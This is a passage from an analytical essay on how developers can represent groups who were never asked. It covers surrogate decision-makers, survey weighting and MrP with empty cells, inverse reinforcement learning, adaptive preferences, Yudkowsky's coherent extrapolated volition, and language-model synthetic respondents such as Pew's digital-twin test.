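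Facilitated communication showed how completely a well-meaning helper can replace the person they are meant to speak for. The helper supported the hand or arm of a non-speaking autistic person, who then seemed to type fluent sentences. The helpers believed that the words were the autistic person's own. In 1993, Wheeler and colleagues tested 12 autistic people by sometimes showing them and their helpers different pictures. Nobody typed the name of a picture that the helper had not seen.

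### How well relatives predict

Researchers have measured how accurately stand-ins decide most thoroughly in medicine, where they can ask a patient and a relative the same question separately. Most US states direct doctors to a relative or other surrogate when a patient can no longer decide, and tell the surrogate to make the choice the patient would have made. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe a 2006 systematic review of 16 studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 hypothetical scenarios, most of them about treatment to keep the patient alive. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time.

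Surrogates chosen by patients predicted their wishes no better than next of kin did. Discussing those wishes beforehand didn't improve predictions either, although later evidence on this is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review of research on people losing mental capacity, found median agreement of 71% between surrogates and patients. It includes a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. A structured conversation with someone outside the family may therefore work better than relatives' own conversations at home.

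Shalowitz and colleagues also compared surrogates with a simple rule that used no knowledge of the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. The rule would be wrong about anyone who disagreed with the majority, such as someone who wanted to be kept alive in a permanent coma. The relatives acting as surrogates were no more accurate overall, though they might have been expected to know about such exceptions.

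Surrogates can also agree with most patients yet fail to recognise those with unusual wishes. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs whether, after a stroke, the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment.

| | Patient wanted the drug | Patient refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted "yes" | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted "no" | 4 | 1 |

Surrogates were right in 96% of cases. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, and surrogates said "yes" equally often, so pairing patients with surrogates at random would have produced about 95.1% agreement (0.975² + 0.025²). The kappa statistic measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed chance. Here kappa is (0.960 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, which is poor. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

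Many errors come from people assuming that others think as they do. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, asked 90 pairs of relatives at a Saudi hospital to rank 47 statements about the end of life, once for themselves and once as they thought the other would. The predictions correlated at 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking but only 0.42 with the relative's actual ranking. Allowing for similarities between the two people's views reduced the second correlation to 0.26. Three quarters of participants had said they were familiar with the other's healthcare preferences.

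Couples in Switzerland were similarly overconfident. In *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), more than 80% of 667 people aged 50 and over thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share of exactly correct answers ranged from 35% to 81% across questions. Only 7.5% were badly wrong about how much their partner wanted to live without pain, compared with 42% for how much their partner cared about choosing where to die. Partners did best on a wish that a stranger could have guessed, which broadly fits Chibber's claim that some interests are universal.

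Even a stand-in who predicts correctly may not act on the prediction. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in Britain what chance of success a burdensome treatment would need before they accepted it. When deciding for their partner, participants accepted a chance about 5 percentage points lower than the one they predicted their partner would accept. Participants who had discussed the subject with their partner felt they knew the partner's wishes better, but were no more likely to follow their own predictions. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, five of whom said they had decided by the patient's best interests instead of trying to reproduce the patient's choice. In Burke's terms, these five acted as trustees, although their legal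 role was to act as delegates.

These studies used hypothetical choices, and predicting one person's answer is different from describing a group. Random mistakes about individuals can cancel out when a stand-in estimates how many members hold each view. But if developers recruit several stand-ins from similar backgrounds who all project their own views, they will err in the same direction, and adding more stand-ins will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

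### Imagining blindness and the future

Outsiders without a relative's knowledge sometimes try to acquire it through simulation. Schools, charities and design courses have long blindfolded sighted people to teach them what blindness is like. In "Stumbling in Their Shoes" (2015), Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven found that people who had simulated blindness judged blind people less capable of work and independent living than did people who had not. A blindfold simulates the first few minutes of blindness, but not the years in which blind people learn to use a cane or a screen reader. The exercise might therefore lead a sighted designer to add help that blind users find patronising, and to feel more confident about adding it.

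Research on stand-ins for future generations has measured their effect on decisions, because nobody can compare an imagined future generation with the real one. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested an approach known in Japan as Future Design. Each group of three played one generation in a sequence and had ten minutes to choose between an option that paid them more and a sustainable option that left more for later groups. In some groups, one member negotiated on behalf of later generations. According to *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* (2026), 60% of these groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of groups without such a member.

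A later experiment suggests that people can take on this role without a negotiating partner. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), individuals playing a similar game first put themselves in the next generation's position and said what they would want the present one to do, then made the actual decision. This made them less likely to choose the unsustainable option when resources were running low.

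These results are good evidence that appointing someone to speak for future generations can change a decision. They don't show that the person represents those generations accurately, because the researchers had already decided that later generations wanted more money. Someone told to speak for the future can also easily guess which choice the experimenter hopes for. Real successors might disagree about whether to preserve a forest or a language, but the game doesn't include such disagreements. Saijo (2019), in *Future Design*, describes a first practical trial of the idea in the Japanese town of Yahaba, where some residents took part in planning as people of a future generation. They could draw on what they knew about the town's pipes and finances, but still had to invent their successors' tastes.

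Officials can keep up this kind of pressure longer than a workshop can. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but cannot veto them. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 but did not fill it again after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and the future generations it represented could not object.

### Choosing, briefing and checking a stand-in

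A developer should first ask the group, or organisations its members trust, to nominate people. If the group's interests are unsettled or it distrusts the developer, Mansbridge's argument supports choosing members over sympathetic outsiders. In "Preferable Descriptive Representatives" (2002), the political theorist Suzanne Dovi prefers representatives who have strong mutual ties to the most dispossessed parts of their group. The developer should appoint several people who disagree, and ask each nominating organisation whom it finds hardest to reach. A famous advocate may bring publicity but can also draw attention away from members. In a talk described in the Clayman Institute's *Philosophy professor critically reflects on (non)descriptive representation*, Salkin cites the complaint that the singer Bono has taken up political space that Africans might have had.

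Developers can test a candidate if they can interview at least some members of the group. Suppose an aid worker offers to stand in for the Kenyan herders discussed earlier, and 28 of the 40 herders who can be interviewed prefer animal feed to cash. Someone who answered "feed" every time would be right for 70% of them. The aid worker needs to beat that figure. The developer should also check how many of the 12 who prefer cash she identifies, and record her own preference to see whether she is projecting it onto the herders. The test is weaker evidence of how well she would represent herders whom nobody can reach, since they may differ from the 40.

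The briefing should make clear whether stand-ins are giving their own views as members or speaking for the group, and what authority they have to do so. They need to be free to refuse to speak for the group, as Jay tried to do. Batteux and colleagues' results suggest asking separately what the stand-in would want, what the group would want and what the stand-in thinks should happen, because people otherwise blend the three. "I don't know" and "they disagree" should both be acceptable answers.

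Afterwards, the developer should show the stand-in's answers to group members whom the stand-in did not choose, in a language they know well, and let them correct or withdraw those answers. It should repeat this check, because an account that was accurate at first can go out of date. Delgado and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose participants' priorities had changed a lot by the end of a single exercise. For future generations, who can't make corrections, a developer can appoint two stand-ins with different pictures of the future, have both explain their reasoning, and rely most on the claims they share.

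## Inferring the values of people who were not asked

A developer who cannot reach a group or find a suitable stand-in may still have some evidence about it. Similar people may have answered a survey, or a company may have records of what the group's members bought or where they travelled. Some AI theorists would go further and work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Each method relies on an assumption that is usually hard to test without asking the group itself.

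### Weighting the people who answered

Survey researchers correct an unbalanced sample by giving some respondents more weight than others:

weight = share of the population / share of the sample

If rural people make up 50% of a country but only 10% of a sample, each rural respondent counts five times (50/10) and each urban respondent about 0.56 times (50/90). The weighted sample is then half rural, like the country.

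Weighting works if the rural people who answered think like the rural people who didn't. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) uses separate notation for the average among respondents in a category and the average among non-respondents. A survey measures only the respondents' average. If rural people who distrust AI companies refused to take part, giving rural respondents a weight of five counts each trusting respondent five times. This raises the rural share of the weighted sample without adding the missing distrust.

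When a survey reaches nobody from a group, the group's share of the sample is zero. The weighting formula divides by that share, so the weight is undefined and the analyst has to get an answer from somewhere else.

### Borrowing from similar groups

Political scientists often want to know what people think in a small area where a national survey reached only a few residents. *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) describes multilevel regression with poststratification (MrP) as the dominant method for doing this in places such as US states and Swiss cantons.

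The analyst first sorts the population into cells, each a combination of traits, such as women aged 25 to 34 with a degree. A statistical model fitted to the survey then predicts opinion in every cell. Finally, the analyst averages the predictions, using census figures for the size of each cell:

θ = Σ π_c y_c

Here y_c is the predicted support in cell c, π_c is that cell's share of the area's population, and θ is the estimate for the area.

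The number of cells grows quickly. *Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020), which covers the 2020 presidential election in Belarus, used 700 cells based on sex, age, education, region and type of area. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) reports that most cells were empty or sparse in a survey of 2,002 people. A multilevel model pulls each cell's estimate towards those of similar cells, most strongly where the cell has few respondents. Estimating each cell from its own respondents alone would be unreliable where there are only two, and giving every cell the same average would ignore real differences.

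*Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) states that one version of the method assumes every cell in the population also appears in the sample. That assumption is false by definition for an absent population, but the software will still produce an estimate.

### What fills an empty cell

Suppose a survey asks whether a chatbot should suggest talking to a religious leader when a user describes a family dispute. The survey reaches three of the country's four main groups.

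| | Majority-language speakers | Minority-language speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | 70% in favour | 50% in favour |
| Rural | 60% in favour | Nobody sampled |

An additive model assumes that each trait shifts opinion by the same amount regardless of a person's other traits. In this sample, living in the countryside lowers support by 10 points and speaking the minority language lowers it by 20. The model therefore gives rural minority-language speakers 70 − 10 − 20 = 40%. Analysts usually model yes-or-no answers on a log-odds scale, which gives 39% here.

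Suppose the true figure is 75%, perhaps because religious leaders in minority villages also settle land disputes and people there rely on them. The estimate is then 35 points too low, and nothing in the sample would show the error. The model fits the three observed cells perfectly because it has three quantities to adjust (a starting level and two shifts). Testing it on respondents held back from the fitting would not help, because they come from the same three cells. Surveying ten thousand more of the same kinds of people would only make the 40% look more precise.

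The estimate also depends on how the analyst sorted people. If the analyst had recorded only where people live, rural minority-language speakers would have received the rural figure, 60%. If the analyst had recorded only language, they would have received 50%. The same responses can therefore produce an estimate of 60%, 50% or 40% for the missing group, depending on the analyst's categories. Alcoff's observation that anyone who draws a group's borders is already making a claim about its members applies literally here. Language models used to predict a group's answers also have to fill empty cells, but their assumptions are harder to inspect.

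A check against the national result could miss most of the error. Suppose the population is 40% urban majority, 30% rural majority, 10% urban minority and 20% rural minority. The model estimates national support at 59%, but the true figure is 66%. The 7-point gap might pass for ordinary polling error, even though the model predicts opposition from a group that strongly supports the proposal.

The analyst could instead report only what the survey establishes. The three sampled groups contribute 51 points to national support, and the missing group could add anything from 0 to 20, so national support is between 51% and 71%, ignoring sampling error. The analyst can conclude that most people in the country are in favour, but support within the missing group could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

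Marbach applies this kind of reasoning to gaps in census data. To protect privacy, a statistical office might publish that half of an area's people are rural and 30% speak the minority language, without saying how many of the rural people speak it. Analysts often assume that the two traits are independent, which would make 15% of people rural minority-language speakers. Marbach instead finds the lowest and highest estimates of opinion that fit the published tables. For a set of Swiss referendums, these ranges were narrow enough to distinguish areas of higher and lower support.

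These ranges take the predicted opinion in each cell as given, so they do not account for errors in the prediction for an empty cell. With the additive predictions above, the estimate is 59% however many rural minority-language speakers there are, so the range shrinks to a single number and wrongly suggests certainty. With the true figure of 75%, the range would run from 59% to 69.5%. Swiss researchers can also compare their estimates with referendum results, but absent populations rarely vote on how a chatbot should behave.

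Surveying a few members of a group changes the estimate for that group only slightly. Suppose the survey finds four rural minority-language speakers, three of whom say yes. If cells typically differ from the additive prediction by about 5 points, a standard multilevel calculation gives the four people's answers 4% of the weight and the prediction 96%, so the estimate rises from 40% to only about 41%. (Individual answers have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and cells a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025, and 4/(4 + 0.24/0.0025) = 0.04.) The survey would need 96 such people before their answers counted as much as the prediction. Some caution about four respondents is reasonable, but a developer who publishes the 41% should also publish the number of respondents from the group.

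### Learning values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and searches for rewards that would explain it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a developer specifies the reward and the system searches for behaviour that earns it. The inverse method is attractive when a group is hard to survey, because its members may still leave records of clinic visits, purchases or journeys.

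The algorithm needs a rule that connects what people do with what they value. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a common one, in which the probability of choosing option i is proportional to exp(βu_i):

P(i) = exp(βu_i) / Σ_j exp(βu_j)

The value of option i to the person is u_i, and the sum covers every option the person could have chosen. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the option they value most. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick it. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. We can infer only the product of β and u from choices, so a person who doesn't care which option they get looks the same as one who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly.

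In a hypothetical village, people who fall ill can see a local healer or take a bus to a clinic. The bus runs on 20% of the occasions when someone is ill. When it runs, people choose the clinic half the time, so they go to the clinic on 10% of all occasions. An algorithm that has no information about the bus and assumes β = 1 infers that people value the healer more than the clinic by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The true gap is 0, because people with a real choice pick each option equally often.

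More data would make the algorithm more confident in the wrong answer. If a health ministry then halved the bus service because villagers seemed not to want the clinic, visits would fall to 5%, the inferred gap would grow to 2.9, and the ministry would take this as confirmation.

Freedman and colleagues call this kind of mistake choice set misspecification. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because he didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet on the shelf. A robot that assumes he saw both infers that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

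In experiments on small grids, a simulated person demonstrated a route and a simulated robot inferred what the person cared about. In most random trials, a mistake about which options the person had did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The same paper also proves that such mistakes cancel out on average if they are equally likely in either direction and the person would have made the same choice anyway. But in the worst cases, the robot treated the person's best available choice as the worst possible one and learned the opposite of what the person wanted. These toy experiments don't show how often this happens with real people. But poverty and isolation mostly remove options, so a developer can't expect mistakes about poor people's options to cancel out.

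Recording when the bus runs would fix the example as stated, but someone must still decide what counts as having an option. The bus may run but cost a day's wages, or the clinic's staff may not speak the patient's language. A villager may stay away because a nurse humiliated her sister. If the developer counts the clinic as available in these cases, the algorithm will record each one as a dislike of medical care.

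In *Women and Human Development*, Martha Nussbaum (2000) argues more generally against economists who define a preference as whatever a person's actions reveal. The same action can be described in several ways, she points out, so nobody can tell whether two choices are consistent without first interpreting what the person was trying to do. The simplest way to interpret the villagers' choices is to ask them. Failing that, the ministry could run the bus every day for a few months. If visits rose to half of all occasions, the obstacle was probably transport. If they stayed at 10%, the villagers might dislike the clinic, face some other obstacle, or have grown used to doing without it.

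### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers call the last of these possibilities an adaptive preference. The social theorist Jon Elster compared it to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen worried that hungry, ill and homeless people may learn to expect little and take pleasure in small mercies. As Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, this worry was one of Sen's reasons for refusing to measure how well people are doing by their happiness or satisfied desires.

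Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached their village, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. An algorithm trained on their earlier behaviour might have inferred that clean water mattered little to them.

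Nussbaum rejects two ways of handling such cases. One, which she calls subjective welfarism, counts all existing preferences equally, which implies that women who don't campaign for clean water don't need it. The other, which she calls platonism, treats people's wishes as irrelevant to what is good for them. That would ignore the fact that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and wouldn't have gone back. She proposes a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, and asks governments to provide the opportunity without forcing people to use it. On this view, the ministry should keep the bus running and let villagers go on seeing the healer.

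Critics object that the idea of adaptive preferences gives outsiders a licence to overrule the poor. An expert can count a poor woman's preference when she agrees with the expert and call it adaptive when she doesn't. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, argues in *Amartya Sen as paternalist* (2011) that Sen's use of the idea tends towards a dangerous paternalism. Postcolonial feminists such as Mohanty came to a similar worry by objecting to the portrayal of Third World women as victims. Khader (2017) reports in *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory* that some Western feminists fear that dropping this portrayal would mean keeping quiet about oppression. Disabled people face the same problem of being overruled when others treat their contentment as proof of lowered expectations.

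Serene Khader has tried to keep the concept of adaptive preferences without giving outsiders licence to override what people say they want. Her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that we don't think the person would have formed in better ones. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she wants outsiders to treat oppressed people as agents making reasonable choices among limited options, and to avoid blaming their cultures for the limits.

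Robeyns lists three mistakes that Khader warns outsiders against. They may mistake an external constraint for a fact about someone's psychology, as the algorithm did when it inferred that people disliked clinics they had no bus to reach. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a mother skips treatment to pay school fees. Or they may fail to recognise a good life in a culture or class they don't know. All three mistakes lead outsiders to find adaptation where there is none, so a developer should rule them out before suggesting that a group has adapted.

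There is some evidence that people adapt, but it is limited. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a large study of British people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. This fits adaptation, but some may have left because they needed a wage. The development researcher David Clark concluded in 2009 that the evidence gives the argument only limited support and is hard to interpret.

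Much of the dispute eases once we separate what is good for a person from what others owe her. Nussbaum also writes about Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work. Jayamma didn't protest, because she knew nothing would change. That may have been a sensible way to save her energy, but her employer couldn't cite her silence as evidence that the wages were fair. Similarly, a developer can refuse to treat a group's low demand for something as approval of going without it, and can do so without claiming that the group's members are confused about their own lives.

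Khader argues that an aid worker who suspects that a group's preference is adaptive should first try to understand with the group how it affects their lives, and then work with them to find a way to change things. A developer who can't reach the group can't do this. Suspected adaptation is then a reason to report more uncertainty and keep options open, but it doesn't justify replacing the group's apparent preference with the developer's own.

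### Coherent extrapolated volition

Khader's definition depends partly on what someone would have wanted in better conditions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) based a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do on a similar question. He wanted to avoid writing his own moral opinions into such a system.

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. Nobody could usefully ask this Fred how to design an AI, but he still wouldn't want anyone to build one that turned the solar system into paperclips, although he may not know what a paperclip or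 a solar system is.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone. The AI would model people's minds and work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where the resulting wishes agreed. Yudkowsky describes three things that should make it more cautious:

- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.
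- **Spread** is how unpredictable the wish is.
- **Muddle** is how far the wish contradicts itself.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. It should also take less agreement to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act. Both rules could help a minority that cares intensely about an issue most people barely notice. But Yudkowsky had second thoughts about fixing these rules in advance, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' design with a better one.

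CEV can include people whom nobody has consulted because it relies on a model of each person's mind rather than on their answers. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, counts every living human equally, including young children and uncontacted tribes. It argues that ignoring powerless people would be unfair, that they will be present in the future the AI shapes, and that their relatives might take offence. It leaves out the dead and non-human animals, partly because they can't protest or withdraw their support.

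These reasons do not fit together well. An uncontacted tribe can't withdraw support from an AI project either. Future generations will live in the future the AI shapes, yet the AI does not extrapolate their wishes, so they would have to rely on living people to care about them. A reader commenting on the page lists other possible rules, such as weighting people by their current influence or counting everyone who has ever lived, and doubts that any of them is an obvious point of agreement.

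Including someone doesn't guarantee that the result will respect them. Yudkowsky worries that extrapolating an infant's wishes alone could produce a strange "super-infant" instead of an adult, so he would let humanity's combined wishes decide how infants develop. He also concedes that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. His main safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it. An absent group would depend on the judge to notice what was wrong.

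The 2004 essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (CEV) sets out what Yudkowsky wanted but not how to build it, and he declared parts of it obsolete within two days. Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at an advanced AI. Developers can still use the underlying idea on a small scale by asking what a group would want if its members understood the issue.

### Who defines the ideal

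The main objection to idealisation is that whoever defines it shapes the result. Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each desirable by its own standards. He hopes that a reasonable first version would let humanity's extrapolated wishes rewrite the procedure, but the first version determines what those wishes are.

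Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) explains why the problem is hard to escape. Suppose reading a certain novel would turn an altruist into an egoist, without telling her anything false. Her ideal values would then be selfish or generous depending on whether the idealised version of her has read it. The order in which she learns things could matter too. Somebody has to choose even the requirements that sound neutral, such as empathy or calm reflection, and facts alone don't determine the choice.

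Letting each person choose how they should be idealised can be circular. People have conflicting views about this and can make mistakes, so we might want to know what they would choose if they were wiser, but that requires the definition of "wiser" we were looking for. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them by the best procedure. It is also not enough that the idealised person approves of how they were idealised, since successful brainwashing would produce the same approval.

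The danger is greater when the person belongs to a group the developer doesn't know. A developer might imagine a villager who "knew more" as one who had read medical textbooks, and conclude that she would choose the clinic. But she could also know more about how the clinic has treated her people, or what the healer does for families after a death. Macaulay wanted to educate some Indians in English tastes and opinions. He could have described them as people who "knew more", and some of them might have agreed.

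Defenders of idealisation can reply that reasonable procedures will often converge. Carlsmith grants that few of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium. Arbital suggests that nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes would rule out an AI that destroyed humanity for paperclips. It also suggests that people would still disagree about pizza toppings, which the AI should leave alone. This reply works best for survival and basic health, which Chibber's universal interests already cover. It is weaker on how to mourn, raise children or use land, where an outsider most needs to know what a particular group values.

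Yudkowsky recommends a much stricter rule for humans who help one another than for a superintelligence. He says a person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and should accept the friend's disagreement if the friend has already heard the argument. Suppose a herding community asks for a well at a place where, unknown to them, the groundwater contains arsenic. A developer can safely infer that they would want it somewhere else. The developer can't as safely infer that they would give up herding if they had studied economics, because the herders never get the chance to hear the argument and disagree.

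## Using a language model as the stand-in

Language models are cheaper than human stand-ins and can produce answers for almost any group a developer can name. The developer describes a person or group, gives the model a survey question and records the reply as if it came from that person or group. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that companies already sell these synthetic respondents as a way to get survey answers within minutes, including from populations that are hard or expensive to reach. Absent populations are the hardest of these to reach, and models also have the least information about them.

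### How developers build synthetic respondents

The simplest method is persona prompting, in which a developer tells a language model to answer as a person with stated traits, such as a 45-year-old woman in rural Ghana who finished primary school. The developer repeats this with other descriptions until the mix of personas matches the population. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) argues that this doesn't require records of individuals. Its personas' traits came from a group's overall demographic breakdown, and the model produced 5,441 responses in an hour for $0.70.

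A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from one real person's recorded profile, which may include demographic details, earlier survey answers or an interview transcript. In one use, which *Necessary for What?* (2026) calls survey extension, researchers put new questions to the twins of people whose records they already hold.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on survey questions and a population's answers to them, so that it reproduces those answers without a long description of the population. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, note that fine-tuned models can predict answers to the kinds of question they trained on but do less well on new ones.

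The developer also has to decide how to read the model's answer. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the developer can look up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to a question. Or the developer can ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each option. For the same question, a model might give "yes" a token probability of 95% but write that 60% of the group would say yes. If the software always takes the most likely token, a thousand identical personas will all say yes.

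Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the two readings, stated percentages and token probabilities, on the World Values Survey. The top answers differed on 37% of questions, averaged over three models. The stated percentages were closer to the real spread of opinion, because the token probabilities were concentrated on one or two options.

A model that states percentages can still look better informed than it is. One model's percentages matched opinion in Mongolia better than in all but one of the 66 countries and regions in the survey, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so a vague guess scored well. A developer could easily mistake a similarly vague guess about an absent group for knowledge.

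### From silicon samples to individual twins

The idea attracted wide attention in 2023, when Argyle and colleagues published "Out of One, Many". They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real respondents to US surveys and found that its answers, which they called "silicon samples", reproduced patterns of opinion in many subgroups. In the same year, "Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?", by Santurkar and colleagues, compared models' answers with American opinion polls. The models' answers were closest to those of liberal, highly educated and well-paid people, and matched those of older, religious and widowed people poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match only slightly.

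Researchers then tried to build simulated "twins" of individuals. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), a paper from a company that builds such simulations, describes a project that interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each. The resulting agents predicted people's answers about 85% as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Another set of twins did well on their first tests, but their responses to new material correlated with the real people's at only about 0.2. This fits Toubia's (2025) conclusion that twins capture some relative differences between individuals but not yet the judgements of a specific person.

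### Pew's test of digital twins

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, published in September 2026, tested digital twins under unusually good conditions. Pew built twins of members of its American Trends Panel, a nationally representative panel of US adults, and asked the twins nearly 300 questions that the members had answered in three surveys between January and April 2026. The comparisons covered 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 people.

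Each twin's profile included the member's age, race, education, income, county, religious attendance and recent votes. Pew Research Center added to it 71 answers the member had given in a 2025 survey of political attitudes. GPT-5.1, playing a social scientist, then wrote notes on what the profile might imply. Claude Opus 4.6 took the survey as that person, one question at a time, with its earlier answers in view. The twin took the survey in Spanish if the member had.

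The twins' results differed from the members' by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of questions. Some of the largest errors made a common opinion within a group look almost universal.

| Response | Real panel members | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic adults at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | 43% | 97% |
| Republicans and Republican leaners with a favourable view of Israel | 58% | 95% |
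| Democrats and Democratic leaners who call billionaires bad for the country | 45% | 86% |
| Adults who know which right the First Amendment guarantees | 52% | 98% |
| Adults who approve of Donald Trump's performance as president | 34% | 46% |
| Adults who have heard a lot about data centers | 25% | 3% |

The twins also missed less common opinions even when they got the majority right. Support for legal abortion was 62% among the twins, close to the 60% among real panel members. But no twin said that abortion should be illegal in all cases, while 11% of the real members did. Pew Research Center found that on 47% of questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose. This never happened with the real panel.

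The average error was 15.1 points for Black adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults, 13.5 for Asian adults and 12.5 for White adults. The twins were less accurate for Black than for White adults in all three surveys, by about 1 to 4 points. But Republicans had the largest error, at 16.1 points, so racial minorities weren't the only groups that were hard to simulate. The error for the whole population, 12.4 points, was lower than for any of these groups, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel when the groups are combined. A developer who checked only the national totals would overestimate how well the twins represented each group.

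Pew acknowledges that asking a model directly for a population's percentages is generally more accurate than using twins, but says it used twins because they reveal where a model goes wrong. The errors also differed by model. On a subset of questions, GPT-5.1 made Americans look more extreme than they are, while Opus made them look more moderate.

Still, these were errors about people Pew knew well. It had their votes, their religious attendance and 71 of their opinions, and the model had learned from a vast amount of text by and about Americans. A developer without such records for an absent population can't build twins and has to use persona prompting with a label and perhaps some census figures. As with an empty cell in a survey, the answer then comes from patterns in other people's data or from what outsiders have written about the group. Pew could also discover that its twins were wrong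 about the World Cup because it had asked real Hispanic adults, but a developer with no answers from the group can't check the model's answers this way.

### When the average is a better guess

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (December 2026) tested persona prompting for whole groups by comparing the answers of three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' estimates for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

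Suppose 60% of all respondents support a policy, but only 50% of those without a degree do. Using the overall figure to estimate support among people without a degree would be 10 points off. A model told to answer as people without a degree might give an estimate of 35%, which is 15 points off. The model's estimate correctly shows lower support in this group, but it exaggerates the difference so much that the overall average is more accurate. Any estimate between 40% and 60% would have been closer than the average.

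The model could also arrive at 35% by estimating support among the whole population at 45%, which is 15 points too low, and then correctly subtracting 10 points for people without a degree. The average-answer test can't distinguish these two errors, because it uses the survey's average, which the model has to guess. A national poll would let the developer correct the model's estimate for the whole population, but wouldn't show how a missing group differs from everyone else.

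Ratto's other findings suggest that the models got many group differences wrong. Depending on the topic, they shrank or exaggerated the differences, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. They were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. On some questions, they erased differences in groups' reported access to services. A health agency relying on such answers might not learn that one group struggles to see a doctor.

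The average represents a disadvantaged group poorly, because using it means assuming that the group's members think like everyone else. It works best as a minimum standard, since a model that does no better than the average adds nothing by taking the group's label into account. The groups in Ratto's study were also already reached by large surveys in two rich countries. Models probably do no better with people who are missing from both the surveys and the training text.

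### Which groups models get wrong

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is a wider test, covering more than 130 countries. It combined 20 datasets and tested how well 45 models could predict the share of people who chose each answer. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means a prediction no better than assuming an even split among the options. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, a model that predicts 58% and 42% scores 40.

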